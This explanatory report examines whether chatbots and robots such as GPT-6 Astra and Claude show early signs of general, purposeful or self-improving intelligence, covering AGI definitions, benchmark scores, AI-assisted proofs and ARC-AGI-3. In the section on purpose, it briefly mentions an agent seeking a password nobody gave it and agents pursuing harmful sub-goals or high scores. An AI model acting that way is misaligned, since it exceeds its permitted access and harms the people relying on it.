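# Do present-day AI systems show early steps toward general, purposeful, self-improving intelligence? The evidence from chatbots and humanoid robots

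## What would count as an early step toward general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, including ones new to it. There is no agreed test for it. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's description of AGI as systems with some "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can learn to solve problems they were not told about when they were built.

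The meaning of AGI has drifted since. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that 100 AI experts asked to define the term would probably give 100 related but different definitions. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived with its model GPT-6 Astra. In a Scientific American article that month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

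Whether a system counts as AGI depends mostly on the definition. It is more useful to ask separately how general the system is, whether it pursues purposes (and whose), and whether it improves itself, because a system can have plenty of one property and none of another.

### From text predictor to agent

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, or contain one. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Afterwards they train the model on examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions. They also train it on problems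 with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, where the algorithm reinforces whatever led to a correct result.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word, which looks like a narrow skill, is a special one because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He thinks a model that has mastered language can do an open-ended set of other things.

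Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, and one frozen model can serve millions of people. Changing the weights for each user would take far more computing, could damage existing skills, and would mean deploying untested models. So a chatbot, meaning a language model that acts only by replying in conversation, does not learn from a conversation as a person would. New information sits in its context, the text it is currently processing, and disappears with that text. Products that seem to remember a user store notes and add them to the context later.

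An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps on a task without a person prompting each one. Software called the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent can use the same model weights as a chatbot.

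Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that companies describe agents differently. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Under either definition, an impressive result belongs to the model and the harness together. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use. That seems right for judging what a product can do, but for judging the model's generality, it also matters whether somebody wrote the harness for that particular test.

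### Generality

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew one definition from many earlier ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. In their example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is "one", which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

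They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

π is the agent, and μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simpler environments count more.

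The formula gives specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what each action has earned and picks the best entry nine times in ten. They also observe that Garry Kasparov would still play formidably if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. No one can calculate the score for a real system, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter say the formula is a definition and not a practical test. It also doesn't account for how much computing power a system uses. A rival definition by Wang, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares with theirs, does include limits on resources. It defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt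 while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

The "Levels of AGI" grid is a more usable measure. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated performance (how well a system does) from generality (over how many tasks). Their placings, shown below, are from September 2023 and are now outdated.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
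| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

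To count as general, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general, but Morris and colleagues do not require it. Clumsiness in a humanoid robot therefore does not rule out AGI in this sense, and agility is little evidence for it.

The grid's creators did not say which tasks to use or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels, and that a laboratory that has its own models wrote them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose work Lassiter and Bent survey, objected to treating breadth as either narrow or general and proposed five steps, from mastery of a single task to the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

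Burnell and colleagues, also working at Google DeepMind, made some progress toward the missing test. They list ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and call for independently checked tasks for each, kept private so that no model can train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tasks under the same conditions. They acknowledge that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking). In the 2023 grid, learning and metacognition are prerequisites for generality.

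Good performance on many kinds of task that resemble the training material is a weak sign of generality. Success on private tasks is better evidence. A strong sign would be learning an unfamiliar kind of task from about as few examples or attempts as a person needs, without anyone rebuilding the system's harness for it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, applies a similar standard to today's models when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. I.Q.-style breadth acquired from that much data still counts as breadth, but it is little evidence of how efficiently the system learns.

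### Purpose

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the agent maximises reward, and whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward. A system could therefore get a very high score without ever forming a goal. Agents built on language models also normally work toward a goal that a person or a training task gave them.

Keeping to an assigned goal over many steps and recovering from setbacks is a weak sign of purpose. Choosing sub-goals is a stronger one. An agent told to repair a program may first write a test, unasked, that reproduces the fault. It may also look for a password that nobody gave it. A strong sign would be a goal that came from no prompt or training task, and that the system kept pursuing from one task to the next, even against its instructions. This is difficult to establish because an apparent goal may be a habit left over from training. An agent that seems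 to want high scores, for example, may simply be repeating what training rewarded.

An agent can be dangerous without having a goal of its own. If it chooses a bad sub-goal while carrying out a harmless assignment, it can do real damage, and the source of the goal makes little difference to the people harmed.

Purpose also differs from autonomy, which concerns how much people stay involved. The OECD's scale, as Lassiter and Bent describe it, ranges from systems that only make recommendations, to those that need approval for each action, to those that act unless someone stops them, to those that act with no human involvement. Feng and colleagues, in the same survey, argue that designers can choose the degree of autonomy independently of capability. Even a thermostat runs unattended for years, and an agent that runs unattended for a day does so partly because its owner allowed it to.

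The words used to describe AI systems also cause confusion. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revives computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code "GOAL" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed in it. Mitchell's modern example is Demis Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players. That was the goal of people at DeepMind, who built a program that won games.

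### Self-improvement

At the lowest level of self-improvement, a model helps AI researchers by writing code or running experiments, while the researchers decide what to try and what to keep. At a higher level, a system carries out a whole project and finds a change to a training method, or to its own harness, that people then check and adopt. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, with less and less human work.

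Not every definition of general intelligence includes self-improvement. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) requires an AGI to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning, while the DeepMind grid requires only that a system can learn new skills. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes a middle level at which AI can replace people in many tasks but people still have to work on making it, so a very general model could still be entirely a human product.

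Faster research is a weak sign, because ordinary tools also speed up research. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers without causing runaway improvement. More useful measures are how much human work remains in each round of development and whether each generation of models shortens the next round by more than the last one did. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a numerical threshold for "self-improving AI". Its conditions include a positive rate of improvement on at least one domain for seven consecutive days, with changes that others can audit. Requiring auditable changes is sensible, but the threshold looks low, since a week of automatic tuning on one kind of problem might go much of the way to meeting it.

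### The first-step fallacy and the reply to it

Calling any of this an "early step" assumes that it leads towards general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a limited task is the first part of a continuous path. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and Mitchell quotes his description of people who think they are inching along a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell notes that admirers later greeted Deep Blue as the first step of a revolution, and that IBM used similar language about its systems, as did commentators about OpenAI's GPT-3.

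In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) says that limited early success is no valid basis for predicting eventual success, since a serious problem may lie ahead, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. That is hard to dispute. He also says there is no reason to think that anyone is making progress towards AI, or that AI is even possible. This second claim is harder to support because it requires evidence of an actual obstacle. Dreyfus pointed to common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

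Those who see early steps toward general intelligence usually reply that their case no longer rests on one success. Deep Blue won only at chess, but researchers now test successive models on many tasks. The trend in the results gives a prediction of how the next model will perform, which could prove wrong when that model is tested.

This reply is good but incomplete, because a monkey that climbs a taller tree every year also produces a trend. The scores have to measure the right thing. Mitchell's point about names applies to tests as well. A "reading comprehension" benchmark covers a very limited version of reading comprehension, and models can do well on it by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions that have little to do with the skill. If developers train on tasks like the ones in the test, rising scores may mostly reflect their effort.

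Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest sorting tasks by difficulty and plotting the success rate at each level, to show the shape of a model's success as well as its average. Of two models with the same average, one may solve nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it, while the other fails on trivial tasks and passes some very hard ones. The paper measures how widely success spreads over the difficulty scale, calls that S, and defines generality as 1/S. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing above, the formula makes S² equal to H³/12, so a more capable system comes out as less general. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems that solve about the same amount, though the underlying distinction between a clean decline and scattered successes still holds.

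Independent testers could help separate the two views by inventing new kinds of task after a developer has frozen a model, ranking them by how hard people find them, and giving them to successive models in the same general-purpose harness. If today's systems are early steps, each model should succeed reliably up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it, and that level should rise from model to model, on kinds of task that nobody had trained for. If the sceptics are right, successes should stay scattered across difficulty levels, gains should cluster where developers have been training, and each new kind of task should need further human engineering.

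The tasks that people find easy are the most informative. If AI systems kept failing at them while solving hard problems, the pattern would closely resemble the lack of common sense that Dreyfus described. Consistent, continuing improvement would rebut the charge that a few lucky successes had fooled everyone, but progress could still level off later.

### Who or what is producing the behaviour

These signs are useful only if observers interpret the behaviour correctly, and people are poor at this. The ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, is people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles a person's. Morris and colleagues likewise distrust Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

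Assessing a robot also requires knowing where its movements and words come from. In scripted behaviour, the robot replays speech or movement that someone fixed in advance. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. In autonomous behaviour, the robot chooses its own actions based on what it senses. Many robots combine these. A robot can keep its balance automatically while a person decides where it walks, or move by itself while reading out lines that a writer prepared.

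A scripted performance can be excellent evidence of how well a robot's motors and joints work, but it is not evidence of generality or purpose. A teleoperated robot may show great flexibility, but that flexibility comes from the operator. Moving a cup just before the robot reaches for it will usually expose a script, but not an operator, who can see the cup move and adjust. To rule out teleoperation, an observer needs to know what signals reach the robot during the demonstration and whether anyone could be sending them.

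## The claims that GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are generally intelligent

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They gave the model tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and everyday reasoning, and judged many of the answers themselves. They made up unusual tasks so that the model could not just repeat something from its training data. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language that scientists use for diagrams, and the model, which worked only with text, wrote code for a crude but recognisable one. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and putting the laptop on top of them.

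"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. The paper acknowledged that its method was informal and partly subjective. It also reported that the model made simple arithmetic errors and was poor at planning ahead, because it produced one word after another and could not go back.

Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that outsiders could not check the claim, because Microsoft had tested a version the public could not use and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Without that data, outsiders could not tell whether a puzzle that looked new closely resembled one GPT-4 had been trained on. The informal testing was also a problem because a striking answer shows that a model can do something once, but not how often it fails. The unicorn is fair evidence against pure memorisation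 but little evidence that GPT-4 could do most of what people can.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Three years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the claim without the qualifier "early" in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems already exist.

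Their argument starts from how we judge people. No single test settles whether a person is intelligent, so we accept several kinds of evidence, and we don't expect anyone to be superhuman. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises the three tiers of evidence that they apply to AI:

- The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level.
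- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Few people ever reach it, so a system can fall short of it and still be generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers. They also consider many features of human thinking unnecessary for general intelligence.

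Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have lowered this standard to good results on tests. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar synthetic data. The reply cites a 2025 study of medical questions in which models still answered correctly with key inputs missing, yet gave unstable answers after minor changes to the questions.

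The reply's other main argument is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded on photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In the reply's modern parallel, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

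The two sides disagree most directly over the definition of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues compare AI with ordinary people and accept a broad record of performance, whereas the reply requires reliable performance under conditions that nobody prepared the system for. Both standards are defensible. But the reply cites Legg and Hutter's definition in support, which counts only the reward an agent earns, regardless of its internal workings. That is hard to reconcile with the reply's complaint about judging intelligence by behaviour.

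The pigeon example also seems to support more testing. We deny that pigeons have abstract thought because they fail when the task changes enough. It would be harder to deny it of a system that kept succeeding however much the task changed. So the disagreement about inner processes depends largely on how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers can test.

The reply makes a good point about reliability. People also make mistakes, but a person who knows that the evidence is weak can say so or ask for help. A system that is equally confident whether the evidence is strong or weak is hard to trust with unfamiliar work, even if its average score is high. The reply's economic evidence is much weaker. It cites economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for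 reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 against an educated adult

Marcus also signed *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tries to measure general intelligence with a numerical score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistical analysis of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

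| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
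| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, as expected of models with frozen weights.

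Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth, so a zero in one lowers the total by only ten points. GPT-5 would have scored 67 with perfect long-term memory, and a system that could learn nothing new from one day to the next could still score 90, although an employee with that disability would be unable to do most jobs. Multiplying the scores instead would reduce the total to zero if any one of them were zero. The total therefore depends heavily on a choice that the psychological theory does not settle, and the profile in the table is more informative.

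*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to how GPT-5 came to score zero on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for the memory tests because they regard these as workarounds that hide a weakness, and the post finds the resulting zero unsurprising. It also distinguishes the claim that some AGI would score 100% from the claim that every AGI would, which it considers plainly false. An AGI might use a notebook where a person uses memory. This is reasonable, and it agrees with the recommendation by Burnell and colleagues to test the whole system that people use. However, looking things up in notes cannot always replace learning them, for example when a skill takes practice.

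As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5 on some of the ten abilities, but without a published assessment there is no basis for giving it a total score.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He stressed how quickly Astra can operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had an interest in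 making the claim.

The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither of them had named a definition or a test. OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

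The AGI Society collected the available evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, though the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, but such uneven scores are still hard to reconcile with a system that matches people on every kind of task. The scores also do not show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, which would require comparisons with human workers across many occupations.

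Researchers have proposed many other tests over the decades, including Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which AI must be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. The AGI Society found that testers had not directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which asks whether a program can create something that its designers cannot explain. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also doubted that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

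Marcus had already offered a more concrete standard. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks in a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they specified that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The placings below are this report's rough judgement from Astra's published results, not Marcus's or Brundage's. "Untested" means that none of the scores above measures the task.

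| Task, in brief | Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarise it accurately | Untested |
| Do the same for a new novel | Untested |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Untested |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly met: strong on ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Untested |
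| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Probably unmet, given its Terminal-Bench score |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little human help | Unmet |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little human help | Unmet |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little human help | Unmet |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into code that a computer can check | Partly met |

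If Astra succeeded at every task that is untested or partly met, it would complete six of the ten. But the list is a hard test of human-level ability. Hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-level book or an Oscar-level screenplay, or make a Nobel-level discovery, so an ordinary person could not reach eight either. The untested tasks are more informative about generality, because many people can follow a film or summarise a novel.

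Astra's performance on the last task is better documented. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. In a second example, they supplied a correct proof about matrices, and Astra returned a different correct one.

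A new proof of a theorem is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the original argument works. Marcus and Brundage asked for existing proofs to be converted, so a new proof does not quite meet their condition.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

The strongest evidence that such systems do more than imitate comes from research mathematics. A proof of an open problem cannot have been copied from the training data if nobody had solved the problem before, and checking the proof in Lean leaves little room for wishful interpretation.

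The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its system had proved this can happen. The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth external force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force in two of its four versions, so a proof of this kind would resolve it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

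The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as much more capable than Astra. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* repeats a figure of $15 million from The Guardian.

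The agents did the mathematics, but people contributed a good deal, and nothing suggests that the agents chose the goal. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to separate groups of agents. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff judged Navier-Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the new result. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through.

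The agents also had human mathematics to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or layers, into one that reaches infinite speed. The remaining step was to make the force in their construction smooth enough for the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

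There was also a dispute about whether OpenAI had benefited from other people's work. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone saw their work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The pair had not solved the prize problem by then, so the agents had no finished proof to copy. The rumour may still have helped OpenAI, since it is easier to commit large resources to a problem that seems solvable.

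Checking has mostly supported the theorem and raised doubts about the written paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but found that it does not follow the argument in the paper. One example concerns an operation N, which differentiates a function F in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹. The paper and the closest Lean theorem bound the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives as follows:

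$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The Lean version needs control of five extra derivatives of F instead of four, so it is a weaker result with a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code cannot be used to verify the paper, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

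### Yang-Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a proof in any number of dimensions of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the least space in which a needle can turn. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start working through it. At a Royal Society meeting three days later, mathematicians complained about secrecy and about the large number of papers that people can hardly read.

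The third result concerns Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the first half. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

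On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

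Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Some early news reports called the claim unverified, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Their volunteers checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
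2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reproduced the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two whose makers have formally proved that they cannot accept a false proof.

This is about the strongest check possible for a proof that nobody has read in full. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general version. On the same day, he and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no external force. The Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked that paper.

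Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me". According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a lesser result. Anthropic says that the model volunteered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is a small example of an agent adding a step to an assignment, though people had set the goal.

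The Clay Institute had not decided by December whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate the era of AI (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, welcomed the proof but called its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying".

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

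These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rephrase what people have written. One could still say that the models recombine known techniques, but most mathematicians do that too, and experts had failed for years to find the combinations in these proofs. There is now a serious case that AI systems have reached part of the superhuman tier, by the standard that Chen and colleagues proposed in February.

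It is less clear how much this shows about general intelligence. Lean can reject a false proof automatically, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also use this kind of check to train models. Few other kinds of work have such a check. A lawyer has no program that certifies an argument before the hearing, and a doctor cannot try a thousand treatments on one patient. A system that succeeds once after many failures can still be useful in mathematics, but office work requires most attempts to succeed.

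A mathematical problem also comes with a complete and precise statement, whereas much ordinary work begins with finding out what somebody wants, which facts are missing and whether circumstances have changed. Solving the Riemann hypothesis does not test the ability to do this, and the reply in *Nature* made a similar point about unfamiliar conditions. The AGI Society also pointed out that different systems produced these results. OpenAI's internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof and Anthropic's model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so neither can count as an achievement of Astra.

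Comparing Astra with Deep Blue would still be unfair, because Astra not only writes Lean proofs but also uses computers, writes software and plays games it has not seen before. Mathematical ability in these models has grown alongside other abilities, which suggests that these abilities share at least some underlying skill. The best evidence of how much they share would come from work where nobody can check each attempt automatically.

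The second half of the Yang-Mills problem may test how much the models depend on earlier human work. Witten knows of no earlier work on it comparable to Balaban's and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved this half soon, it would be much harder to argue that AI succeeds mainly where people have already done most of the thinking.

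## How AI systems learn unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do, which would be one strong sign of generality. The test consists of 135 small video games. The player is told the controls but not the rules or the aim, and has to work those out by playing.

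Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle showed a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have since done much better. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

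ARC Prize suspects that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles similar to its own. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be harder to prepare for.

### One game, move by move

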